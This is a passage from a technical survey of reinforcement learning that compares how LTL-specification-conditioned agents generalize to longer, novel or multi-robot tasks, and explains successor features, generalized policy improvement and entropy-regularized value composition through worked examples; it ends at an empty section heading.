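A formula's length and nesting depth can vary separately. "Visit ten rooms in any order" is long but shallow, because it joins ten short formulas with "and". Visiting the rooms in a fixed order nests each requirement inside the previous one. This difference matters to a network that reads the syntax tree. DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and StructLTL follow a path through the automaton. That path is a flat list of steps in both cases, so deeper nesting matters to them only if it makes the list longer.

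### Longer and deeper formulas

Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) introduced *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark with 19 environment variants, including LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and a simulated robot arm that must reach some coloured regions and avoid others. They trained five systems for 15 million steps each, using the same policy network design, and tested them on five familiar and five unfamiliar formulas per environment.

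One familiar LetterWorld task is to reach C without touching A or B, then F without touching D or E. One unfamiliar task is to reach E without touching C or D, then G without touching F, then H, then J without touching I, and finally K. Both groups use the same operators and propositions, but every familiar formula has two or three goals, while every unfamiliar one has five and usually deeper nesting. The benchmark's main comparison therefore tests length and nesting together.

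Longer tasks are harder even for an agent that interprets them perfectly, because each extra goal is another chance to fail. The familiar formulas have 2.6 goals on average. If every goal carried the same independent risk of failure, an agent that succeeds on these formulas with probability p would succeed on five-goal formulas with probability p^(5/2.6). The table gives success rates on familiar and unfamiliar formulas, with this rough estimate of the effect of length alone in brackets.

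| System | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59 → 0.01 (0.36) | 0.58 → 0.04 (0.35) | 0.37 → 0.00 (0.15) |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 → 0.66 (0.59) | 0.85 → 0.63 (0.73) | 0.90 → 0.82 (0.82) |
| RAD embeddings | 0.91 → 0.79 (0.83) | 0.92 → 0.69 (0.85) | 0.96 → 0.75 (0.92) |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 → 0.70 (0.70) | 0.84 → 0.71 (0.72) | 0.98 → 0.95 (0.96) |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 → 0.94 (0.96) | 0.98 → 0.96 (0.96) | 1.00 → 1.00 (1.00) |

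The results for DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL are within 0.02 of the estimate in every environment. Their performance drops about as much as expected if they handle each goal in a long task as well as each goal in a short one. The estimate is crude because goals differ in difficulty, but it gives no sign that the unfamiliar formulas caused a further drop for these two systems. Guo and colleagues attribute the general decline to unfamiliar automata and longer subgoal sequences, but they don't separate these causes from the added risk of having more goals.

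The systems that encode a whole formula or automaton fell further below the estimate. The time limit may partly explain this for RAD embeddings in ZoneEnv. Agents using them averaged 715 steps in successful runs on unfamiliar formulas, and the limit was 1,000, so a somewhat slower run would have counted as a failure.

LTL2Action failed almost completely. Its encoder's depth limit explains little of this. The encoder cannot use information from more than eight edges below the root of the syntax tree, but at most the final goal of these formulas lies that deep. In the 2021 experiments, LTL2Action scored 0.99 on chains twice as long as its longest training chains. Those chains used only "until" to order their goals, while all five unfamiliar formulas here combine "until" with "eventually". LTL2Action may not have learned how the two operators interact. Its low scores on the familiar formulas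 suggest that it had not learned even short combinations well.

Some features of the benchmark favour GenZ-LTL, which the same researchers developed. Every observation separates the readings about propositions from the rest, as GenZ-LTL's observation reduction requires. The goals in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv never vanish, so a myopic policy loses little. The formulas that the benchmark classes as unfamiliar are also not equally new to every system. GenZ-LTL reads one subgoal at a time, so a formula with five familiar subgoals contains nothing new for it.

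### Running out of time or breaking a rule

A run can fail because the agent does something forbidden or because it does not finish in time. The success rate hides this difference. On the unfamiliar formulas, the failures break down as follows:

| System | LetterWorld: broke a rule | LetterWorld: unfinished | ZoneEnv: broke a rule | ZoneEnv: unfinished | Arm: broke a rule | Arm: unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
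| LTL2Action | 23% | 76% | 40% | 56% | 53% | 47% |
| GCRL-LTL | 10% | 24% | 11% | 26% | 17% | 1% |
| RAD embeddings | 11% | 10% | 15% | 16% | 2% | 23% |
| DeepLTL | 3% | 27% | 13% | 16% | 2% | 3% |
| GenZ-LTL | 0% | 6% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

With the robot arm, GCRL-LTL succeeded slightly more often than RAD embeddings, but nearly all its failures were violations. When RAD embeddings failed, it was mostly because they didn't finish the task. They would be the better choice if touching a forbidden region could injure someone.

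DeepLTL broke the rules in 3% of LetterWorld runs on familiar and unfamiliar formulas alike, and its additional failures on the unfamiliar ones were all unfinished runs. In those runs the agent probably got stuck rather than moved too slowly, because its successful runs on unfamiliar formulas averaged only 14 steps and the limit was 75. It also failed to finish 14% of runs on familiar formulas, so the problem was not limited to the longer, unfamiliar ones.

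Endless tasks produced many more violations. In one group of LetterWorld tasks, the agent had to keep visiting five letters while always avoiding six others, which occupy 12 of the 49 squares. DeepLTL visited a forbidden letter in 37% of runs, GCRL-LTL in 56% and GenZ-LTL in 3%. DeepLTL may have struggled partly because its published training curriculum includes at most three forbidden letters in any step.

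An agent can also obey every prohibition and still fail, so violation rates alone can be misleading. Some of the arm tasks required the gripper to enter one region, remain there forever and never touch the other three. Each step spent there should count as a visit to an accepting state. GenZ-LTL broke no rules but averaged only one visit, compared with 0.8 for DeepLTL and 1.9 for GCRL-LTL. On the corresponding ZoneEnv tasks, GenZ-LTL averaged 8,042 visits.

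### More alternatives and more prohibitions

Guo and colleagues also varied length and disjunction separately in LetterWorld. When the agent only had to reach letters in order, with nothing to avoid, LTL2Action, RAD embeddings and DeepLTL succeeded less often as the sequence grew from two goals to ten.

In the next test, the agent could choose among several letters at each step. This cannot make the task harder for an ideal agent, which could ignore the extra options and go to the same letters as before. Yet LTL2Action and DeepLTL tended to succeed less often as the number of options grew. The decline therefore points to a problem with how these systems represent the task. DeepLTL adds up one vector for each acceptable assignment, so a larger set of options can produce a sum unlike any in its training. When the agents succeeded, they often needed fewer steps per goal, as expected with more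 letters to choose from.

StructLTL makes a separate path for each option, so its policy never has to handle "A or B or C" as a goal. But the number of paths multiplies with each step, so a sequence of ten steps with two options each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths.

Extra prohibitions, by contrast, make the task itself harder, because avoiding more letters may require a longer route, or there may be no safe route. A lower success rate is therefore weaker evidence of a representation problem. Violations rose substantially for the systems that do not model safety explicitly. GenZ-LTL had the fewest violations, but its success also fell. Its observation reduction merges everything forbidden into one reading, so more prohibitions do not give its policy a new kind of input. Harder routes are a more likely explanation for its drop in success.

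### Larger conjunctions and sequences of twelve goals

In their warehouse environment, Jackermeier and colleagues trained each system on conjunctions of at most two propositions, such as "carrying a crate and in region A", then tested it on conjunctions of three. In the three harder tasks, the robot also had to put both objects down without leaving the region.

| Task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
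|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a crate and a vase into region A | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Carry both into region B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Carry both to the door | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Carry both into region A and put them down there | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Carry both into region B and put them down there | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Carry both to the door and put them down there | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

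The last three tasks are also longer, so these scores alone do not show how much of the difficulty comes from novelty. But the fifth task also appears in the main experiments, where training included conjunctions of three propositions. There DeepLTL scored 0.58, GenZ-LTL 0.78 and StructLTL 0.97. Leaving out the larger conjunctions therefore lowered DeepLTL's score by 0.47, GenZ-LTL's by 0.13 and StructLTL's by 0.08. The results varied widely between training runs, so the two smaller differences may be due to chance.

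DeepLTL's large loss is consistent with how it represents goals. It learns one vector for each complete assignment, such as "crate, vase and region B are true and everything else is false". In the restricted training, this assignment could appear among the many acceptable outcomes for "crate and vase", but never as the only acceptable one. StructLTL learns a vector for each proposition and adds them, so it represents this assignment as a new sum of three vectors it has already learned.

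A second test used formulas that nested up to 12 goals, with nothing to avoid, whereas StructLTL's training sequences had at most two steps. Its success declined with length but remained high, and it did better than the other systems. This may be partly because its attention mechanism gives little weight to steps far ahead in the sequence. In ZoneEnv, the twelfth step has about 0.4% of the weight of the first if the two are otherwise equally relevant, so it barely changes the policy's input until the robot gets closer to it in the sequence. Longer formulas also took little extra time to prepare. In the warehouse, building the automaton and the Boolean formulas took 0.36 seconds for two goals and 0.43 seconds for twelve.

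These formulas describe a single chain of goals, so they do not test whether StructLTL can handle a large automaton with many branches. They also don't forbid anything, so the agent can fail only by not finishing the chain.

### Propositions absent from training

Most of these systems learn a separate vector for each proposition or assignment, so a new proposition has no trained vector, even if it closely resembles a familiar one. For example, an agent that can reach zones in 1,000 shades can have no usable input for a new shade.

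LTL2Action can handle new letters when the formula and the grid use matching labels, and GenZ-LTL can handle new colours when the sensors for each colour are identical. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) requires neither condition. It treats a proposition as a predicate with numbers filled in. For example, "at a blue zone" becomes at(0, 0, 1), where the numbers are the amounts of red, green and blue.

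PlatoLTL computes the vector for a proposition in three steps:

1. It looks up a learned vector for the predicate, such as "at".
2. A small network turns the numbers into a second vector.
3. Another network combines the two.

The rest of the system resembles DeepLTL and StructLTL. It follows a path through the automaton, encodes each step's Boolean formula with a graph network, and processes the steps with a GRU. Nearby colours tend to produce similar vectors because they pass through the same network, so what the agent learns about one shade also affects its behaviour towards others.

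Cloete and colleagues built two environments to test this. RGBZoneEnv is a version of ZoneEnv that draws new zone colours at the start of every episode. The robot's lidar reports the distance and colour of the nearest zone in each direction. In FalloutWorld, an agent moves on a grid to given coordinates without exceeding a given level of radiation. It sees a picture of its position and a map of the radiation.

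In two environments, PlatoLTL handled unseen propositions almost as well as the ones it was trained on. In the first, it was trained on 1,331 colours and tested on 1,000 others. On six complex finite tasks, it succeeded in 97.4% to 100% of runs with the training colours and 98.4% to 99.8% with the unseen ones. In FalloutWorld, it was trained on 228 propositions and tested on 226 others. Its success rate ranged from 91.2% to 99.0% on the training propositions and from 90.4% to 99.3% on the unseen ones.

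DeepLTL and LTL-GNN, an earlier system that reads Boolean formulas with a graph network, did not generalize to unseen propositions. They also learned the large vocabulary slowly. After 100 million steps in RGBZoneEnv, their success on the training colours was still between 58% and 85%. With enough training, they approached PlatoLTL's performance on those colours. In FalloutWorld, which has a smaller vocabulary, LTL-GNN or DeepLTL did better than PlatoLTL on four of the six endless tasks measured by visits to accepting states, though some of the differences were small.

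The test measures interpolation within a familiar range. Both groups of colours come from the same red-green-blue space, and their sizes, 1,331 and 1,000, are the cubes of 11 and 10, which suggests that the training colours form a regular grid and the test colours lie between them. PlatoLTL also cannot handle a new predicate. For example, learning to reach zones of many colours would not teach it what "carrying a vase" means. Someone must also supply a detector for whether each new proposition is true.

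### Two robots and one formula

A formula can also assign work to several robots, such as requiring two robots to be in blue zones at the same time and later in green zones together. Guo and colleagues tested such formulas in ZoneEnv, ignoring collisions, with policies that had each been trained with a single robot. A central program builds the automaton for the whole task, selects its shortest successful path and gives each robot its part of the current subgoal.

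| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate goals for each robot | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Joint goals that both must meet at once | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| A mixture | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

On the joint tasks, all three systems broke a rule in at most 4% of runs. In most failures, the robots ran out of time before meeting all the joint goals. Each robot sees where its teammate is, but its subgoal doesn't include what the teammate still has to do. A robot that reaches blue first should wait there, but GenZ-LTL's training doesn't include waiting.

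Guo and colleagues argue that such tasks need communication or a policy designed for coordination. They left out LTL2Action and RAD embeddings because a vector for the whole team's task does not show which part belongs to which robot. The multi-agent method by Yalcinkaya and colleagues avoids this by giving each robot its own automaton from the start.

### Families of tasks with a number

Some tasks form a series. When a robot arm moves a tower of blocks one at a time, each transfer has the same logical structure, but the heights of the two towers change. Subramanian, Roy and Bansal (2026), in *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications*, try to learn how the policy should change from one task in the series to the next. No network reads the specification. Instead, a formula generates the weights of the next policy from those of the current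 one:

πᵢ₊₁ = κ_m ⊙ πᵢᵐ + … + κ₁ ⊙ πᵢ + κ₀

Here πᵢ is the list of all the weights in the policy for task i, the power applies to each weight separately, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two lists. The method learns the coefficients κ. Suppose a robot on a line moves by w − x, where x is its position and the single weight w is its target. If the target shifts two metres to the right with each task, then κ₁ = 1 and κ₀ = 2 give the correct policy for every task in the series.

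The group's earlier method, GenRL, learns the coefficients by reinforcement learning on all the training tasks at once. The rewards from different tasks can pull the coefficients in conflicting directions, and this gets worse with more tasks. The new method, DIBS, has two stages. It first trains an ordinary policy, called a teacher, for each training task. It then adjusts the coefficients until the generated policies choose nearly the same actions as the teachers.

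This works only if the teachers change gradually. Two networks can behave alike with very different weights, and no simple formula would then map one set of weights to the other. DIBS therefore penalizes each teacher during training for the squared distance between its weights and the previous teacher's. In a simulated drone experiment, the best run solved 26 unseen tasks with this penalty and 3 without it.

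Subramanian and colleagues tested DIBS on a planar car, a two-link arm and two drone models. They counted a task as solved if the policy satisfied its specification in more than 90% of 1,000 runs. Across all benchmarks, DIBS solved 3.82 times as many training tasks as GenRL and 6.19 times as many unseen ones. These ratios do not give the proportion of tasks solved. Part of the gain on unseen tasks probably comes from DIBS learning the training tasks better, but training success is not sufficient for generalization, since a single network that imitated all the teachers, with no formula linking the tasks, learned many training tasks and still generalized poorly.

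The training set always includes the first and last tasks in the series, so every unseen task lies between two training tasks. If the method succeeds on a tower of 8 blocks after training on the first, last and some intermediate transfers, that does not show it could add a ninth block.

The right policy can change abruptly even between familiar tasks. Suppose the goal lies behind an obstacle and the robot's starting point moves from left to right. Once the starting point passes the middle, the robot should switch from going around the left side to going around the right. The specification keeps the same form, but if a single smooth formula sets the policy's weights, the robot tends to keep going around the same side. In an additional experiment, Subramanian and colleagues trained the teachers without the distance penalty, sorted their routes into left and right groups, and fitted separate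 coefficients to each group. The generated policies then switched sides as the starting point passed the obstacle.

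## How far can successor features carry old policies to combined tasks?

Unlike specification-conditioned policies, composed policies can have some guarantees before any test. The agent keeps the policies it learned for simple tasks and calculates how well each would do on a new task before acting. With successor features, this calculation takes little computation when the tasks share an environment and differ only in their rewards. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) introduced successor features and a rule for combining the stored policies.

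### Separating the reward from the policy

Let φ be a list of numbers, called features, that describes what happens in one step. One feature might be 1 if the robot collects coffee on that step and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the reward in every task is a weighted sum of these features:

r = φ · w

The dot means "multiply matching entries and add". A task is then just a list of weights w. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted features it can expect to collect:

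ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … | the agent starts in s, takes a, then follows π]

Here φ₀ is the feature list on the first step, φ₁ on the second, and so on. Because w stays constant during a task, it can move outside the expectation:

Q(s, a) = E[φ₀ · w + γφ₁ · w + γ²φ₂ · w + …] = ψ(s, a) · w

The agent can learn ψ as it would learn a Q-function, with features in place of rewards. It can then evaluate the policy on any new weights with one multiplication per feature. For example, a policy trained only to fetch coffee can be evaluated on every task involving mail.

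### Generalized policy improvement

Suppose the agent has stored several policies and receives new weights w. It computes the Q-function Qᵢ = ψᵢ · w of each stored policy πᵢ and acts by the rule

π(s) = the action a with the highest Q_max(s, a), where Q_max(s, a) = maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

This rule is called generalized policy improvement. The agent applies it in every state, so it can switch between stored policies or take an action that none of them would take.

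The new policy is at least as good as every stored one, from every state. To see why, take any stored policy πᵢ. Its value satisfies

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[r + γQᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′))] ≤ E[r + γQ_max(s′, π(s′))]

because π picks the action with the highest Q_max at s′. This holds for every i, so it also holds with Q_max(s, a) on the left. Applying the inequality again to the Q_max on the right adds a second step of π, then a third, and so on. After k steps the remaining Q_max term has weight γᵏ, which shrinks to zero, and what is left is the value of following π. Therefore Q_max ≤ Q^π. If each stored Q-function is wrong by at most ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ).

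Being at least as good as the stored policies does not make the new policy optimal. If each stored policy πⱼ is optimal for its own weights wⱼ, Barreto and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where Q* is the optimal Q-function for the new task and φ_max is the greatest length of the feature list. The bound is small if the agent has already solved a task with similar weights.

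The first experiment used a four-room environment with 12 objects of three classes. The reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. The successor-feature agent's average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which itself earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. The agent kept learning during each task, so these figures do not measure zero-shot performance alone. In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained on four target positions also improved at reaching other targets, for which it had no dedicated policies.

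### Coffee and mail on a clock face

Suppose a robot is in a circular corridor with 12 cells, numbered like a clock. The coffee machine is at 12 and the mail room is at 3. At each step, the robot can move one cell either way or stay put. It collects each item once, by entering that item's cell. The two features are "coffee collected" and "mail collected". The coffee policy takes the shortest path to the coffee and then stays there, and the mail policy does the same for mail. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

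The robot starts at 1 o'clock with weights (1, 1), so each item is worth 1. Neither stored policy fetches both items from this cell; the coffee policy earns 1 and the mail policy earns 0.9. With generalized policy improvement, the robot fetches both. Stepping to 12 collects the coffee, and following the mail policy from there collects the mail on the fourth step, so the successor features are (1, 0.729) and the value is 1.729. No other action has a higher value, and no policy can earn more.

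Now the robot is at 4 o'clock with weights (1, −0.5), which reward coffee and penalize mail. The short route to the coffee goes through the mail room.

| First move | Then follow | Successor features | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| towards 3 | coffee policy | (0.729, 1) | 0.229 |
| towards 3 | mail policy | (0, 1) | −0.5 |
| stay | coffee policy | (0.656, 0.9) | 0.206 |
| stay | mail policy | (0, 0.9) | −0.45 |
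| towards 5 | coffee policy | (0.590, 0.81) | 0.185 |
| towards 5 | mail policy | (0, 0.81) | −0.405 |

The robot goes through the mail room and earns 0.229, although the longer, eight-step route would earn 0.478. A step towards 5 has a low value in the table because a robot following the coffee policy would turn back from there. The rule accounts for only one action outside the stored policies, and the longer route requires several in a row.

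The theorem's bound is too loose to be useful here. The nearest stored weights are (1, 0), at a distance of 0.5, so the bound on the loss is 2/0.1 × 0.5 = 10, but no policy can achieve a return above 1 in this task.

### Paying for both is not paying only for both

The weights (1, 1) led the robot to collect both items, but they do not express the task "collect both". Ignoring discounting, the total rewards compare as follows:

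| Items collected | Weighted sum | "Coffee and mail" | "Coffee or mail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| coffee | w₁ | 0 | 1 |
| mail | w₂ | 0 | 1 |
| both | w₁ + w₂ | 1 | 1 |

"And" requires w₁ = w₂ = 0 and also w₁ + w₂ = 1, which is impossible. "Or" is also impossible, since it requires w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The difference can change what the robot does. Suppose it can make only one stop. The coffee machine and the mail room are each one step away, and a service desk eight steps away supplies both coffee and mail. With weights (1, 1), the desk is worth 2 × 0.478 = 0.957 and the coffee machine is worth 1, so even an optimal robot fetches only coffee. No other weights make the desk the best choice, because its value is 0.957 times the average of the two weights, and the average never exceeds the larger weight.

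*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to rewards that are not exact weighted sums of the features. However, an agent that approximates "and" by a weighted sum still pursues a different task from the one specified.

A third feature, equal to 1 on the step that completes the pair, fixes the reward. "Coffee and mail" then has weights (0, 0, 1). "Coffee or mail" has weights (1, 1, −1), which reward the agent only for the first item it collects. But a task may require any combination of items, and ten items have 1,023 non-empty combinations. The agent must also remember what it has collected. In the four-room environment, the 12 objects can be present or absent in 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and each combination may require different values at the same position.

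Even with the right feature, the stored policies may not help. Suppose the robot starts at 7 o'clock on the clock face, and the coffee policy goes clockwise when both ways are equally long. Whatever the robot does first, each stored policy would then fetch only its own item and stop. Every action therefore has value 0 for "coffee and mail", and the rule cannot choose between them. The agent needs at least one stored policy that fetches both items. The Boolean task algebra of Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoids these problems for goal-reaching tasks by learning a richer value function.

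### Universal successor features

An agent can also learn successor features for policies it has never stored separately. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) train one network ψ(s, a, z), where z is the list of weights for which a policy is optimal. The value of that policy on a task w is ψ(s, a, z) · w. For a new task, the agent can set z = w and rely on the network to generalize, apply generalized policy improvement over the training weights, or do both.

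Their small example has a traveller who likes coffee and food. The traveller knows the café with the best coffee, which has features (1, 0), and the restaurant with the best food, which has features (0, 1). Five other places offer a mixture, but finding them carries a small penalty. If the traveller wants both equally, with weights (0.71, 0.71), either known place is worth 0.71, and a balanced one is worth 1 before the search penalty. Policies trained for coffee alone and food alone never use the other places, so combining them is suboptimal for most of the 50 test weightings. The universal network trained on the same two tasks but also learned about policies for randomly chosen weights, and quickly came close to optimal.

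In a three-dimensional room with four types of object, an agent trained on four tasks, each rewarding one type, and was then tested on unseen weights, some negative. This time, improvement over the four training policies generally worked better than setting z = w. Adding the policy for z = w to those four sometimes made results worse, probably because the network's estimates for it were inaccurate. When Borsa and colleagues trained the network on a wider range of z, setting z = w worked almost as well as improvement over the training policies.

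### Changing the weights along the way

A robot that knows what it is carrying could use the weights (1, 0) until it has coffee and (0, 1) afterwards. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) builds a general method on this idea. A high-level policy chooses weights, and generalized policy improvement uses them to select actions until a "stop" action scores highest. The high-level policy then chooses new weights. The paper compares the stored skills to piano keys and a weighted combination to a chord.

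They state that a single chord cannot implement a strict "and". With a sequence of chords, however, the task's reward need not be a weighted sum. The high-level policy must then learn when to play each chord, so it can no longer solve a new task of this kind zero-shot. An automaton can supply the order instead, as in work by Kuric and colleagues.

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot with eight controlled joints had to reach a target that moved each time. Its three basic skills were walking at 0°, 120° and 240°. High-level policies that could choose among four, six or eight evenly spaced directions did much better than one limited to the three basic skills. More directions slowed learning but gave better final results.

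### Enough policies for every weighting

The theorem on generalized policy improvement guarantees that the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy. The combined policy is therefore optimal for every possible weighting if the stored set contains an optimal policy for each one. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) calls such a set a convex coverage set and gives an algorithm for finding one.

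On the clock face, with the robot starting at 1 o'clock and weights that sum to 1, the search goes like this:

1. Begin with the coffee and mail policies. They are equally good at weights of about (0.47, 0.53), where each is worth 0.47.
2. Train a policy for those weights. It fetches coffee and then mail, and is worth 0.86.
3. The new policy and the mail policy are equally good at about (0.15, 0.85), where each is worth 0.77. Training there produces a policy that fetches mail and then coffee, worth 0.86.
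4. The two new policies are equally good at about (0.33, 0.67). Training there brings no improvement, so the search ends.

The two orders of collection cover every weighting. The algorithm needs to check only such crossing points because the value of the best stored policy, plotted against the weights, consists of flat pieces. The largest gap to the optimum always lies at a corner of this plot. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) describes the geometry behind this. The successor features of all possible policies form a convex shape, and each corner of the shape is optimal for some reward. In one cell of a 3 × 3 grid with two features, the shape has five corners. The paper's exact computation of the shape does not scale to large, unknown environments.

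Alegre and colleagues tested their algorithm on a task in which a submarine collects treasure in a 10 × 11 grid under a time penalty. After the algorithm had learned three policies, generalized policy improvement over them recovered every policy in the full coverage set.

The guarantee covers weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, so penalizing a nuisance, such as the mail in the earlier example, requires a feature that is already negative, like the submarine's time penalty. The guarantee applies to the average over the starting states, and it covers "and" only if one of the features expresses it.

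A coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of features. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of stored policies by training a high-level policy that takes the task's weights as input and varies the chord from state to state. They prove that this method behaves optimally for every weighting, with no more stored policies than a coverage set. In a mining task with three features, two or three stored policies were enough for nearly optimal results.

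The same stored policies can be used for some tasks that cannot be expressed as a weighted sum, provided that in every state the right action is optimal for some weighting. In a 10 × 10 grid, the robot had to collect every item of one type before touching any of the other type. It succeeded after training a new high-level policy for this task, while an agent that learned from scratch failed.

### Successor features within zero-shot reinforcement learning

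*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into direct methods, which learn a value function that takes the reward as an input, and compositional methods, which learn something about future behaviour and combine it with the reward at test time. Successor features are compositional. Their error comes from having too few stored policies, rewards that the features cannot express, and inaccurate estimates of ψ. Universal successor features remove the error from having too few policies but may make the estimates of ψ less accurate. When Di Ventura and colleagues measured these errors in a grid with 104 states, the methods had similar total error and differed mainly in its source.

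Forward-backward representations, another compositional method, need no hand-chosen features. They learn to express how often each policy will visit each future state s⁺ as a product of two networks, F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺). For a new reward r, the agent computes z as the average of B(s) · r(s) over states in its data and takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If the product is exact, the resulting policy is optimal for any bounded reward on states, including one given only for having both coffee and mail. In practice, the product is approximate because the two networks' outputs have limited size. The state must still record what the robot has collected.

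## Can the value functions of entropy-maximizing policies be combined?

Generalized policy improvement requires evaluating how well each stored policy would do on the new task. If the agent learned its skills under an objective that also rewards randomness, it can sometimes skip this evaluation and combine the Q-functions by simple arithmetic. The result is exact for some forms of "or" and approximate for "and".

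### Rewarding randomness

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning changes the objective to

E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ + α · H(π(· | sₜ))) ]

H is the entropy of the policy's choice, which is 0 if one action is certain and log n if n actions are equally likely. The temperature α sets how much randomness is worth relative to reward. The soft Q-function gives the expected value of this objective after action a in state s, leaving out the entropy of the choice at s itself. For an optimal policy it satisfies

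Q(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)], where V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

The sum runs over actions. This "log-sum-exp" is a smooth version of the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. The optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). For Q-values of 10, 6 and 0, the probabilities at temperature 4 are about 69%, 25% and 6%. At temperature 1, the first action has a probability of about 98%. As the temperature approaches 0, the policy approaches an ordinary one that always takes the best action.

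### Todorov's linear equation

Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, found a class of problems in which exact combination is possible. Each state x has a cost q(x) and "passive dynamics" p(x′ | x), the probabilities of the next state if the controller does nothing. The controller may replace p with any distribution u over the same next states, but it pays the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(u‖p), the average of log(u/p) under u. The lowest achievable future cost v satisfies

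v(x) = q(x) + min over u of [ KL(u‖p) + E_u v(x′) ]

With this particular control cost, the minimum equals −log E_p[exp(−v(x′))]. Writing z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which Todorov calls desirability, gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · E_p[z(x′)]

The equation no longer contains a minimum and is linear, so any weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. Suppose several tasks share dynamics, state costs and terminal states, and differ only in their final costs fₖ. If a new task has final cost f with exp(−f) = Σ wₖ exp(−fₖ), its desirability is Σ wₖzₖ in every state, where zₖ is the desirability for task k. Its optimal controller mixes the optimal controllers of the original tasks, giving controller k the weight wₖzₖ(x) / Σ wⱼzⱼ(x) in state x.

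Todorov combined controllers for two targets in a model of a human arm. The combined controller moved the hand to one target or the other, depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something pushed the hand. The method requires knowing the passive dynamics in advance. For the arm, these dynamics formed a matrix with about 20 million rows and columns, though nearly all entries were zero.

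### An exact "or"

Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, carry the result over to agents that learn by trial and error. They replace the entropy bonus with a penalty, α times the divergence from a fixed reference policy π₀, such as choosing uniformly at random. They also assume that

- transitions are deterministic,
- the tasks share their states, actions and terminal states, and differ only in the rewards at terminal states,
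- there is no discounting, and any policy that might never reach a terminal state has an unboundedly bad value.

Let s′ be the state that action a leads to from s. The soft Bellman equation is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log Σ π₀(a′ | s′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/α)

Dividing by α, exponentiating and writing Z = exp(Q/α) gives

Z(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/α) · Σ π₀(a′ | s′) Z(s′, a′)

This is linear in Z, like Todorov's equation. All the tasks share it at non-terminal states, so a weighted sum Σ wₖZₖ satisfies it too. At terminal states, the sum is correct if the new task's reward is α log Σ wₖ exp(rₖ/α). The new task's optimal soft Q-function is therefore

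Q(s, a) = α log Σ wₖ exp(Qₖ(s, a)/α)

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

At positive temperatures, this solves a softened "or". If the coffee task gives a reward of 1 at the coffee machine and the mail task gives 0 there, the combined reward with equal weights is 0.62 at temperature 1 and 0.93 at temperature 0.1. The weights express a preference between the two goals, but they matter less as the temperature falls. Suppose an action has a value of 4 for coffee and 2 for mail, regardless of temperature. With weights of 0.1 for coffee and 0.9 for mail, its combined value is 2.49 at temperature 1 and 3.77 at temperature 0.1. In the limit of zero temperature, it is 4 whatever the weights, because the log-sum-exp becomes a maximum. Taking the larger of two ordinary Q-values therefore solves "or" exactly under the same assumptions, whereas generalized policy improvement guarantees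 only a policy no worse than the stored ones.

At a positive temperature, the optimal policy can take pointless actions. *Will it Blend?* (van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, describes an agent that can step right, which takes it to the goal, or left, which leaves it where it is. Either step gives a reward of −1. With a uniform reference policy and a temperature of 1, the optimal policy steps left 18% of the time.

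The other assumptions matter too. Discounting would raise the sum in the equation for Z to the power γ, and the equation would no longer be linear. For random transitions, van Niekerk and colleagues give a counterexample with three actions and three final states:

| Action | Red | Purple | Blue | Larger of the two Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
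| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For "purple or blue", action c always succeeds. The maximum of the value functions favours a or b, which succeed 90% of the time, because it scores each action on only one goal and leaves out the times the action misses that goal but reaches the other.

The experiments used a grid-world video game with six objects, in three colours and two shapes. The agent saw only the screen image. Van Niekerk and colleagues trained one network to collect purple objects and another to collect blue ones. When the agent acted on the maximum of the two networks' values, it took the shortest path to any purple or blue object. They report that it was harder to train a single network to collect either kind of object without favouring one. With too much entropy its behaviour was extremely random, and with too little it settled on one kind.

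### An approximate "and"

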